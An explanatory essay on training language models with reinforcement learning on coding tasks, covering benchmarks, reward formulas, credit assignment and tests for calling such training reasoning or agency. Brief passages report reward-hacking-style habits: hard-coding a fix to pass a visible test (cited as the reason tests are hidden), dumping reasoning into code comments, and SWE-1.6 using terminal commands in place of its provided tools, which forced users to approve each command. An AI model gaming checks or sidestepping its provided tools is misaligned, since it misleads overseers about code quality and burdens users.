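# Reinforcement learning on coding tasks: reasoning training or agency training?

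## What is reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and why is it hard to classify?

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, or coding RL, is a way of training large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a programming problem, and a separate program scores the attempt, usually by running tests on the code. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that mathematics and coding came first in this kind of training and that coding remains a major source of demand.

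Researchers disagree about how to classify reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Some treat it as reasoning training, which aims to improve the thinking a model does before it answers. Others treat it as agency training, which aims to improve how a model acts over many steps in an environment that responds. Fixing an ordinary software bug can involve both.

### A bug in an algebra library

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. One of its functions, kernS, turns a formula typed as text into an expression that the library can work with. A user reported that kernS crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1) because it tried to use a variable, "kern", before setting its value. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reprints the report as an example of a well-posed task, along with the test that a repair must pass, which requires kernS to return 2x/(x − 1) for the same text.

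To fix this, a programmer must work out why the line that sets the variable doesn't run for this formula, and what the function should do in that case. This part looks like reasoning, and a good programmer could do it with a printout and a pencil. The rest looks like agency, because the programmer has to find the function among the files of a large project (a short search, since the user's report names the module), reproduce the crash, change the code, run the tests, and start again if the change fixes the crash but breaks a formula that used to work.

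A developer has two main ways to train a model on the kernS bug. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a finished example, such as the repair that SymPy's programmers wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several repairs without being shown an answer, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Barber and Denain point out that supervised fine-tuning can use a single good example, while reinforcement learning needs attempts whose scores differ. With reinforcement learning, the model therefore learns nothing from a bug that it always fixes or never fixes.

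The score in reinforcement learning is called the reward. Earlier chatbot training took its rewards from a model of human preferences, so they were only as good as that model's predictions of what people like. A formula or a program is easier to judge because a computer can compare the answer with a key or run the code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls training with such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason the method became central to reasoning models between 2024 and 2026.

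The kernS bug passed the screening for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects on which researchers score models by running tests. Each task has some tests that fail on the broken code and must pass after the repair, and others that already pass and must keep passing. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. To build the set, 93 programmers checked 1,699 tasks from an older collection, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them for vague reports, unfair tests or other faults. The checkers judged that a developer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 repairs and more than an hour for only 45. Scores on the set rose from 40% to over 80% within a year, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed", so a high score on it deserves some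 caution.

Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Suppose a model repairs kernS half the time. Its pass@1 on that bug is 50%, its pass@2 is 75%, and its pass@10 is about 99.9%, even though the model is the same. According to Anthropic's guide, pass@1 is usually the figure that matters in coding, since a programmer wants the first repair to work.

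A language model on its own only produces text. To run SymPy's tests it needs a harness, a program that gives it tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. A model working in such a loop is an agent. Harnesses make a large difference to results. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier version of SWE-bench in an early harness built on document retrieval and 28.3% in a better one. So some of an agent's competence comes from its harness and not from training.

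A developer can use these pieces to turn the kernS bug into a training task in two quite different ways, both scored by the same tests. In the single-turn version, the prompt contains the user's report and the relevant source files, and the model gives one complete answer with no feedback before the tests score it. In the multi-turn version, the model gets a terminal and a working copy of SymPy, and it can act on the result of each step until it stops or runs out of turns.

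### From puzzles to repositories

Researchers judged models' code by running it before coding RL existed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a collection of short, hand-written programming problems, and scored each answer with unit tests, which are small checks that a piece of code returns the right result. Until then, researchers had mostly compared a model's program with a reference solution word by word. The 2021 paper points out that two programs can look different and do the same thing, and it found that wrong programs often got higher similarity scores than correct ones. HumanEval was used to evaluate models, not to train them, but the same tests could also supply a reward for training.

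In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use those steps well. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In programming contests o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to this model, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

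Contest problems suited the method because each one is self-contained, can be stated in a paragraph or two, and has solutions that can be checked quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used this approach to train its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training data. The mathematics data held 26,000 questions, with a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The coding data held 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues, each with faulty source code and tests that it failed. The paper's summary gives 17,000 as the total for all the coding data, so the exact mix is uncertain. DeepSeek classified all of this data, including the bug fixes, as reasoning.

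The larger step towards real software came in February 2025 with *SWE-RL*, in which Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, trained a model on changes that programmers had made to public projects. Others had stayed with contest puzzles, they explain, because puzzles are easy to run, whereas a real project takes time to run and often has no ready-made environment. They avoided this problem by not running any code. The prompt included the full text of the relevant files, the model answered once, and the reward measured how closely its edit resembled the one the project had accepted. This return to the old likeness score brought back the weakness that the HumanEval paper had described, but it made a vast store of real repairs available for training.

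Multi-turn training does run the project, which takes extra infrastructure. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of the research, explains that every rollout (one complete attempt at a task during training) needs its own isolated copy of the project, because the model may edit or delete files and one attempt must not affect another. Wolfe quotes a team that started 512 such copies in parallel at each round of training and crashed the software that managed them.

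Commercial suppliers now sell ready-made tasks of this kind. Barber and Denain describe the standard form as a software repository frozen just before a bug fix, an operating system and tools for working on it, and a grader that runs the tests. Their interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 a task. One founder had seen the tasks grow from SWE-bench-style repairs towards something more like a programmer's working day, with GitHub, a project tracker and a code editor in the environment, and another expected the field to move towards longer tasks. Office work such as spreadsheets and expense reports is also a growing area. In about two years, the typical exercise went from a puzzle with one written answer to a job inside a working project, though the earlier exercises stayed in use.

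### Two labels for the same work

AI companies have classified the same kind of coding task, a GitHub issue with a set of unit tests, in different ways. Wei and colleagues present their training on real bug fixes as a way of advancing "LLM reasoning", and DeepSeek's data list also places such tasks under reasoning. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified, which contains the same sort of bug, as one of the tests it uses to track "Model Autonomy", a risk category that covers a model's ability to act by itself.

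Both choices are reasonable, because fixing the SymPy bug takes both abilities and a passing test doesn't show which one made the difference on a particular attempt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates the older kind of reinforcement learning from the agentic kind by the number of steps. In the older kind, the episode ends after one reply. In the agentic kind, the model takes many steps, sees only part of its surroundings, and changes them as it goes. This distinction separates the two versions of the kernS task well enough, but it doesn't cleanly separate reasoning training from agency training, because the survey lists reasoning among the abilities that agentic training builds, along with planning, tool use and memory.

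Recovery from mistakes best shows the difficulty. It sounds like an agent skill, since agents try something, see it fail and try something else. But OpenAI lists it among the things o1 learned in its chain of thought: to "recognize and correct its mistakes", and to change approach when the current one does not work. A model without a terminal has to catch errors by rechecking its own steps, while a model with one can find them by running tests. These may be one skill or two. If they are one, contest puzzles train much of what people call agency, and repository work trains much of what people call reasoning.

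### What depends on the label

The explanation of recent progress depends on this classification. The best-known measure of that progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with the relevant expertise on a range of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. If a skilled programmer needs fifteen minutes to fix a bug like the one in kernS, it is a fifteen-minute task, however long the model takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against confusing the horizon with the time an agent can work unattended.

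Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons have since grown much longer, and *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its trend line only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to "greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning, and capacity for tool use", a list that includes both reasoning and agency skills. Since the tasks come almost entirely from software engineering and research, coding RL is a likely cause of some of the growth. Someone who counts it as reasoning training will take the growth as evidence that models think better, and may expect similar gains wherever hard thinking is the obstacle, while someone who counts it as agency training will conclude that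 models have become better at keeping a job going, and will expect gains in work that takes many steps and gives quick feedback.

The label also matters to developers, because some plans would advance AI reasoning while holding back long, unsupervised action. A developer who adopted such a plan would have to decide what to do with thousands of tasks like the kernS bug. If the developer classifies them as reasoning training and keeps them all, the model may also become a capable independent worker. If the developer classifies them as agency training and removes them, the model might miss some of the reasoning gains the plan was supposed to produce. The developer could instead keep the bugs and take away the terminal, but how well that works depends on how much the model can learn from the single-turn version.

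## What happens in one training episode on a code repository?

In the multi-turn version of the kernS task, an episode begins with a copy of SymPy from before the repair and ends with a small change to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The details vary by developer, but the published accounts describe much the same sequence of steps.

### The task and its tests

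Every task starts from a real repository at a pinned commit, a snapshot of the project's files at one point in its history. A container, which is an isolated computing environment, holds those files and the versions of Python and other packages that the project needs. The model also gets a written request, which can be a user's original bug report, as in SWE-bench, or a specification that a programmer wrote for the task.

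Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used 1,700 training tasks built by Surge AI, where all three work. For 1,000 of the tasks, they used newly written specifications, each listing requirements that a test can check one at a time, such as edge cases, output formats, exact function names and behavior that must not change. In the other 700, the model works in a command-line environment and must produce a finished product, which a hidden program checks.

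Each repository task comes with two groups of tests, as in SWE-bench Verified. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the one for kernS, check the requested behavior, and pass-to-pass tests check that what already worked still works. The pass-to-pass tests come mostly from the project's own test suite, though in about half of Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks the task's author added some hidden ones. Developers hide the fail-to-pass tests because a model that saw them could write a kernS that returns the right answer for the tested formula but still crashes on similar ones.

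Many candidate tasks are unusable. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They removed tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks whose tests depended on a name the model could only guess, and tasks whose fix changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines.

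### The loop

Harnesses differ in the tools they offer. Golubev and colleagues provided ordinary shell commands, some search utilities, an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file, and a submit command that ends the attempt. Mehta and colleagues provided only a shell. At each turn the model writes some thinking before its command.

On the kernS bug, the model might search the project for the function, open the file, and run the user's formula to reproduce the crash. It might then edit the function, try the formula again, run SymPy's existing tests and submit. The model's input grows at every turn because it includes every earlier thought, command and output.

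In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recorded this loop for two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, running in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the accumulated text averaged 69,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. In several of the set-ups, reading and searching made up 60% to 80% of tool calls in the first quarter of an attempt and almost none in the last quarter, when the models were mostly editing and running commands.

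An attempt ends when the model submits or reaches a limit. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) gives a limit of up to 100 alternating model calls and commands. NVIDIA then runs the tests in a fresh copy of the container, so leftovers from the attempt don't affect the result.

### The reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the repair passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. NVIDIA uses this rule, and Golubev and colleagues start from it. Mehta and colleagues give partial credit instead:

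reward = (requested checks passed ÷ requested checks in total) × (1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes, otherwise 0)

If a request has 12 checks and the project has 100 pass-to-pass tests, an attempt that satisfies 3 of the checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25. An attempt that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of the existing tests scores 0. The second factor prevents the model from being rewarded for breaking old features while adding new ones, which partial credit alone would allow. A model trained with this reward improved on all six outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried, but they did not train a comparison model with a pass-or-fail reward, so the gains can't be credited to the formula.

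### From scores to an update

A score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The training procedure therefore has the model attempt the same task several times and judges each attempt against the others. A widely used version of this idea is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

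Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, each scored pass or fail, and two succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a bug that it always or never fixes. When each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of this happening is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. At a pass rate of 50%, it is under 1%. Mehta and colleagues calculate that it rises to 43% at a pass rate of 10% and 66% at 5%. Pass-or-fail rewards are therefore most likely to give no training signal on the tasks where the model has the most left to learn.

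A developer can have the model make more attempts at each task. NVIDIA's early experiments used 32, which by the same formula cuts the chance that every attempt fails to about 19% for a task with a 5% pass rate. But attempts at repository tasks take a lot of computing resources and time. With 16 tasks at a time, NVIDIA had 512 containers running at once, and each round of training took at least 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other kinds of reinforcement learning.

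Partial credit can provide a training signal even when none of the eight attempts finishes the 12-check request above. For example, if six attempts keep the existing tests intact, they might score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, while the other two each break an old test and score 0. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight a zero, and so no signal. With partial credit, the best attempt has an advantage of about +1.8 and the two that broke a test have about −1.3, even if one of those two had met all 12 new requirements. There is still no signal if every attempt breaks an old test, because all eight rewards are then zero.

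Dividing by the standard deviation greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, leaves out the division when training its Composer models for this reason, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Suppose all eight attempts pass, but four lose 0.01 for being slightly too long. The standard deviation is then 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed.

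The update also needs a limit on its size, because one lucky attempt shouldn't change the model too much. GRPO compares the probability of each token under the model being trained with its probability under the version that wrote the attempt, and it stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Mehta and colleagues use a variant called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes one ratio for the whole attempt:

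ratio = (probability of the attempt now ÷ probability when the model wrote it)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens the model wrote, so the ratio is an average change per token. They chose it because their model, Kimi K2.7 Code, is a mixture of experts, so only some parts of the network process each token. Small changes in which parts are used make the per-token ratios fluctuate, and a single ratio for the whole attempt is steadier. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and all 128 attempts were used for two updates. After 108 rounds, the model had been through the 1,700 tasks about once.

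### Which words the update trains

The record of an attempt contains the model's thinking, messages and commands, along with output from the shell and the test programs. Mehta and colleagues mask the tool output, leaving it out of the probabilities and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with the text their environments return. Without the mask, training would also adjust the model's predictions of error messages and file listings, which it did not write.

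The training update includes everything the model wrote, including its thinking. GRPO and GSPO compute a single advantage for the whole attempt and apply it to both a sentence of reasoning about kernS and a search command, so the update rule does not distinguish reasoning from action.

The share of thinking in the trained text depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues found that, across five benchmarks, thinking made up 29.0% to 40.7% of the tokens Qwen generated and 45.8% to 67.6% of Gemma's. Most of the rest was tool calls, which reached 48.2% of Gemma's output on SWE-bench Pro. These figures count the repair as a tool call because an edit command contains the new code, so a low share of thinking does not mean the rest was routine.

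*SHERLOC* (2026), which describes a system that finds the code responsible for a bug, reports a larger share of thinking. On SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model used an average of 19,500 tokens of reasoning per attempt, compared with 9,000 tokens of tool output. Finding a bug takes less writing than repairing it, so thinking should take up more of the total. Both sets of measurements suggest that between a third and two-thirds of the trained tokens in a repository task are thinking, but they come from finished models, and the share could shift during training.

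### One score for thousands of tokens

Because one advantage covers the whole attempt, a successful repair also reinforces the wasted steps before it. If the model opened five irrelevant files and then fixed kernS, the update makes opening those files a little more likely. Useless steps should turn up in failures as often as in successes and roughly cancel out, but only over many attempts. Golubev and colleagues describe the resulting updates as noisy and inefficient. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

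The errors do not always cancel. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that when models solved mathematics problems with tools, correct attempts contained about 24 fewer tool-call tokens per turn than incorrect ones over the first 200 training steps, and about 122 fewer over the next 300. When tool calls are concentrated in failed attempts, they receive more of the negative advantages, and training can discourage tool use in general, including the calls that helped. Repository work has some protection against this, because an attempt that never edits a file can't pass, but training could still discourage optional steps such as running an extra test.

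As remedies, Golubev and colleagues suggest rewarding intermediate progress such as fewer compiler errors, training a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going at each step, or starting several attempts from the same half-finished one, so that any difference in outcome must come from the later steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu tried giving a reward at each turn and found that this sped up training, but that final performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm.

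*Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of a later model, says that attempts can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how Cursor has tried to correct mistakes where they occur within an attempt. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a short hint at that point, in this case a reminder of the available tools. They then train the model to behave without the hint as it does with it. They also keep the reward for the whole attempt.

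### What goes wrong

Some tests give different results on the same code. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded the tasks with inconsistent results, which came mostly from calls to outside services and from rounding in arithmetic. This screening matters more when a repair must pass every test of existing behavior to earn any reward. If each of 100 such pass-to-pass tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, nearly 10% of perfect repairs would score zero. When a container crashed, Mehta and colleagues discarded the whole group of attempts and drew another task.

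A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long attempts can reach that limit. Mehta and colleagues leave these attempts out of the update. Golubev and colleagues warn against doing so. In their training, overlong attempts were often ones in which the model was repeating itself in a loop, and when they dropped those attempts, nothing penalized the looping, which could then become more common. The choice may have mattered less for Mehta and colleagues because their limit was higher, at about 262,000 tokens, compared with 65,000 and later 131,000 for Golubev and colleagues.

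Golubev and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for long attempts, which starts at a set number of steps and grows linearly to 1 at the maximum. If the threshold were 60 steps and the maximum 100, a successful attempt of 80 steps would score 0.5. A tight limit can also prevent learning. When Wang and Ammanabrolu allowed a small Qwen model only 10 tool calls per coding task, reinforcement learning left its success rate at 3%. With 40 calls and a longer text limit, the trained model reached 22%.

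When the text grows too long, Cursor has the model summarize its own work and continue from the summary. A hard task may need several summaries. The final reward covers every token in the chain, including the summaries, so a summary that drops an important detail tends to lower the reward and becomes less likely. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarizing prompt.

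Training can also become unstable for reasons that have little to do with code. The ratio in the update is correct only if the developer knows how probable each token was when the model wrote it. During one run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generates attempts, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds, because the recorded probabilities no longer matched those used to choose tokens. Performance recovered once they restored the old behavior.

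A similar mismatch arises when attempts are slow. To keep chips busy, developers generate new attempts while the model is still training on earlier ones, so each update uses attempts written by an older version of the model. NVIDIA found that a lag of four updates was too much for repository tasks. Cursor sends new parameters to the machines that generate attempts, even in the middle of an attempt, so the later tokens come from a newer model. Numerical precision matters too. In one case, Cursor's training broke down after roughly a hundred steps, and Cursor traced the failure to a faster but less exact way of dividing numbers.

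### Training inside the product

Cursor trains Composer in the same harness that its customers use. It maintains a duplicate of its production servers so that tools such as code search behave the same in training as in the product. Any differences are deliberate, such as stricter checks that the model calls tools correctly. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same approach in the training of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and of a search model from the company Chroma. The approach is meant to keep a model from learning to work with one set of tools and then having to use another.

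Schmid describes a second kind of training at Cursor, which has no hidden tests. The company collects text from real sessions, turns users' reactions, such as whether they asked for further changes, into rewards, and updates the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

Training a model to write correct code inside a product also produces unwanted habits. Cursor's model began leaving long chains of thought in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor added further rewards for coding style and communication, and a length penalty that counts thinking tokens, tool calls and turns together.

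The coding company Cognition ran into related problems with its SWE-1.6 model. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that the model learned to search with terminal commands instead of the search tools provided. It solved tasks faster this way, but users had to approve each command. As training went on, the model also thought for longer and took more turns, especially on hard problems, and sometimes checked its work too much.

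## By what test would coding training count as reasoning or as agency?

SWE-1.6 learned both to think for longer and to take more turns, so its behavior does not show whether it was getting reasoning training or agency training. Researchers disagree about how to classify even a single method. Wei and colleagues present SWE-RL as reasoning training, but Zhang and colleagues' survey of agentic reinforcement learning lists it under "Code Agent", next to systems that learn from long multi-turn sessions.

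Zhang and colleagues do not keep to their survey's stated scope here. They exclude training that only raises a model's scores on static benchmarks, and they define agentic training by its many steps in a changing environment. Yet their chapter on code agents opens with methods in which the model writes a function or solves a contest problem in one go, which they include as groundwork for larger software tasks. That is a reasonable way to organize a history, but it doesn't help classify a new training run.

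### How developers label coding tasks

Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, divides its reinforcement learning into named stages. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), "Reasoning RL" covers mathematics, science and code generation, while "Agentic RL" covers web search and work on GitHub issues, scored by unit tests. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps this division. Contest problems and small scientific programs count as reasoning, while terminal work, difficult searches and more than 10,000 software-engineering tasks count as agentic.

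MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made the opposite choice. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) lists four kinds of "reasoning-intensive" training data: nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 contest programming problems, and several thousand software-engineering tasks modeled on SWE-bench, each with a sandbox for running the code. The label seems to depend on how answers are scored, since MiniMax pairs "reasoning-intensive" with "rule-based verification" and its other group contains tasks that need a second model to judge the answer. In its results, MiniMax puts software engineering in a category separate from both reasoning and agentic tool use.

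DeepSeek's labels have changed since it listed R1's bug fixes as reasoning data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports contest programming under "Code" and SWE-bench Verified under "Code Agent". *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts the model's rating on Codeforces, a contest site, among "core reasoning tasks" and treats agentic results separately. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a specialist in "agentic software engineering" and later merging it with four others. Mehta and colleagues also call their training tasks "agentic coding".

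By 2026 most developers had settled on calling training on puzzles reasoning and training on repositories agentic. This works for the common cases, but it classifies a task by its source, which reveals little about what the model does. A bug from a real repository can still be a single-turn exercise. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-Dev model on such exercises, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) presents the result as a "skill prior", a foundation of skills on which a software agent can build, a description that fits neither label neatly.

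### What the money buys

Barber and Denain divide the market for training tasks by subject. Outside coding, their examples include copies of Airbnb, where the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on given dates, and Excel, where it builds a table of revenue by region. Most mathematics problems need no environment, because the model only has to produce an answer.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees said contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Simple copies of websites cost around $20,000 each, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, though that is rare. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

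The company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. DeepSeek says its reinforcement learning budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

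Nobody outside the laboratories can divide these sums between reasoning and agency. A developer who buys the kernS task can use its single-turn or multi-turn version, and suppliers often don't know how their products are used. One founder found it hard to say whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. The direction of spending is clearer. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking, while demand for office workflows and longer tasks is growing. Whether they call it reasoning or agency, buyers are moving towards tasks in which the environment responds.

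### A multi-turn task whose environment never replies

Golubev and colleagues compare the two kinds of task formally. They describe repository work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent's actions change the state of its environment and the agent sees only part of that state. In the multi-turn kernS task, the state is everything in the container, including files and running programs. Each action is one command, along with any thinking that precedes it. Each observation is what the command prints, except the first, which is the user's bug report. The model chooses each action based on its history of earlier actions and observations.

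Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of an action is a product:

probability of an action = product, over its tokens, of the probability of each token given the history and the earlier tokens of that action

Multiplying these together for all the actions gives the quantity that training adjusts. The environment's replies affect it only through the history. Without those replies, the history contains only the bug report and the model's own earlier text, and the interaction reduces to a chain of thought followed by an answer. Golubev and colleagues therefore call single-turn problems a "degenerate case" of multi-turn interaction, in which the environment gives no feedback.

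If this is right, the mathematics of training cannot separate reasoning from agency. Counting steps doesn't help either, because the count depends on how a step is defined. Zhang and colleagues treat a whole single-turn reply as one action, so a programming puzzle has one step. If each token is an action, the same puzzle may have tens of thousands of steps.

The argument also turns a difference of kind into one of degree, because replies vary in how much information they give the model. A harness could answer a failed run of kernS with a full error trace, with the word "failed", or with nothing. Even a full trace is useful only to the extent that the model could not have predicted it. If the source code is in the prompt, a careful reader can work out that the function uses a variable before setting it, and running the code mostly confirms this. But if the crash depends on a file that the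 model hasn't seen, or on the installed version of some other package, the model can't get that information by thinking alone and has to interact with the environment.

The two kinds of training still differ substantially, because training on a special case of a task need not teach every skill the full task requires. Golubev and colleagues make a similar point about SWE-RL. They argue that Wei and colleagues had the model write its whole repair in one pass, and so avoided the difficulties of tracking a changing environment and assigning credit over many steps.

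### Four tests of the training

If the update rule can't distinguish reasoning training from agency training, the properties of the environment might. The simplest test is whether the environment replies before the answer is final. The multi-turn version of the kernS task passes this test and the single-turn version fails it. A developer can apply the test by reading the harness, but the test shows only whether the model can interact, not whether it does. An agent that immediately writes and submits a repair has learned nothing from the replies it could have had.

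Another test is whether the model chooses the next step. Suppose a script shows the model the file containing kernS, prompts it for an edit, runs the tests, shows it the result and prompts it for a second edit. The model gets feedback from the environment, but the script fixes the order of work in advance. In an open loop, the model decides whether to search, edit, test or stop, and training rewards it for deciding well.

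A third possible test is how late the reward comes. Repository training usually gives a single reward at the end, and Kuaishou lists such sparse rewards among the main difficulties of long agentic training. But the length of the delay depends on whether it is measured in tokens or turns. MiniMax extended M1's training until the model could write up to 80,000 tokens in a single answer, more than the 65,000 that Golubev and colleagues at first allowed for a whole repository attempt. A hard mathematics problem can therefore delay the reward by as many tokens as a bug fix does, and the bug fix's delay is longer only when measured in turns.

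Researchers also disagree about which training has late rewards. Zhipu AI writes that automatic checking gives its search and coding agents "dense, reliable rewards", although its web-search agents receive one reward for the accuracy of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues classify the reward used by Golubev and colleagues as a process reward, which judges intermediate steps, although it depends on the final tests and the length of the attempt. A developer can also make rewards come earlier by scoring intermediate steps, without changing the task. How late the reward comes is therefore a weak test of whether training is agency training, though it helps predict how hard the training will be.

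The last test is whether the model's actions change something that lasts. An edit to kernS remains in the file, so a careless one can make every later test run fail until the model finds and reverses it. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions, which either fetch information or alter the environment. Searching SymPy's files only fetches information, so it would pass the reply test and fail this one.

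### Applying the tests

The table applies the four tests to five kinds of coding work in their usual forms. A fixed pipeline is a script that takes a model through set stages, such as finding the faulty file and then repairing it. A multi-hour build is a job such as writing a complete program from an empty folder.

| Kind of task | Does the environment reply before the answer is final? | Who chooses the next step? | How late is the reward? | Do actions change a lasting state? |
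|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming puzzle | No | The model, but only within its thinking | After one answer | No |
| Single-turn patch | No | The model, but only within its thinking | After one answer | No |
| Fixed pipeline | Only between stages | The script | After one stage or after the whole pipeline | Only where the script applies an edit |
| Multi-turn repository work | Yes, after each command | The model | Usually after the last of many turns | Yes, the project's files |
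| Multi-hour build | Yes, after each command | The model, including what to build first | Often after hours of work | Yes, and early design choices limit later ones |

Puzzles and single-turn patches get the same result on every test, though the tasks come from different sources. By these tests, Wei and colleagues were right to call their method reasoning training, and the survey was wrong to group it with agents. The convention that repository work is agentic does not fit this case either, because the model never acts on the repository.

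Coding training for a fixed pipeline may look like reasoning training if judged by the exercises, but like agency training if judged by the deployed system. Moonshot AI applied reinforcement learning only to the stage in which Kimi-Dev writes code, and trained the model in two roles. As a bug fixer, it earned a reward of 1 if its repair passed all the tests. As a test writer, it earned the same reward if its test failed on the faulty code and passed once the official repair was in place. Each exercise is single-turn, but when the finished model works in a pipeline, its output in one stage can affect the next, and the system may look much like an agent from the outside.

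Contest problems can also become interactive. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that shows a model the error messages from its failed solutions and lets it try again. The model gets feedback from its environment, which is a clear mark of agency training, but the task is still a puzzle with few of the other marks. A script fixes the sequence of attempt and correction, and each new solution replaces the last one.

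*GLM-5* presents the hardest case for the four tests. Zhipu AI's reasoning stage includes "tool-integrated reasoning", in which the model answers scientific and mathematical questions with external tools. Its agentic stage includes web searches that require several linked steps. In both, the model receives responses from the environment, chooses its next query, is rewarded for its final answer, and ordinarily changes nothing in the outside world. The two exercises therefore get the same results on all four tests, but Zhipu AI puts them in different stages. It may have separated them by the number of steps or by the skill it wanted to improve, neither of which is in the table.

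Three of the four columns also leave out the length of the task. A yes-or-no test gives nearly the same result for a fifteen-minute bug fix and a six-hour build, although in the build the model must make many more decisions without help and work with their consequences for longer. The most useful tests in the table are who chooses and whether the environment responds, but anyone who cares about long, unsupervised action also has to count how often the model chooses.

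### Two tests of the result

All four tests describe the training tasks, which may not teach the skills they appear to exercise. A developer could train a model in a highly interactive environment and only make it better at Python. The alternative is to measure what the trained model can do on tasks outside its training.

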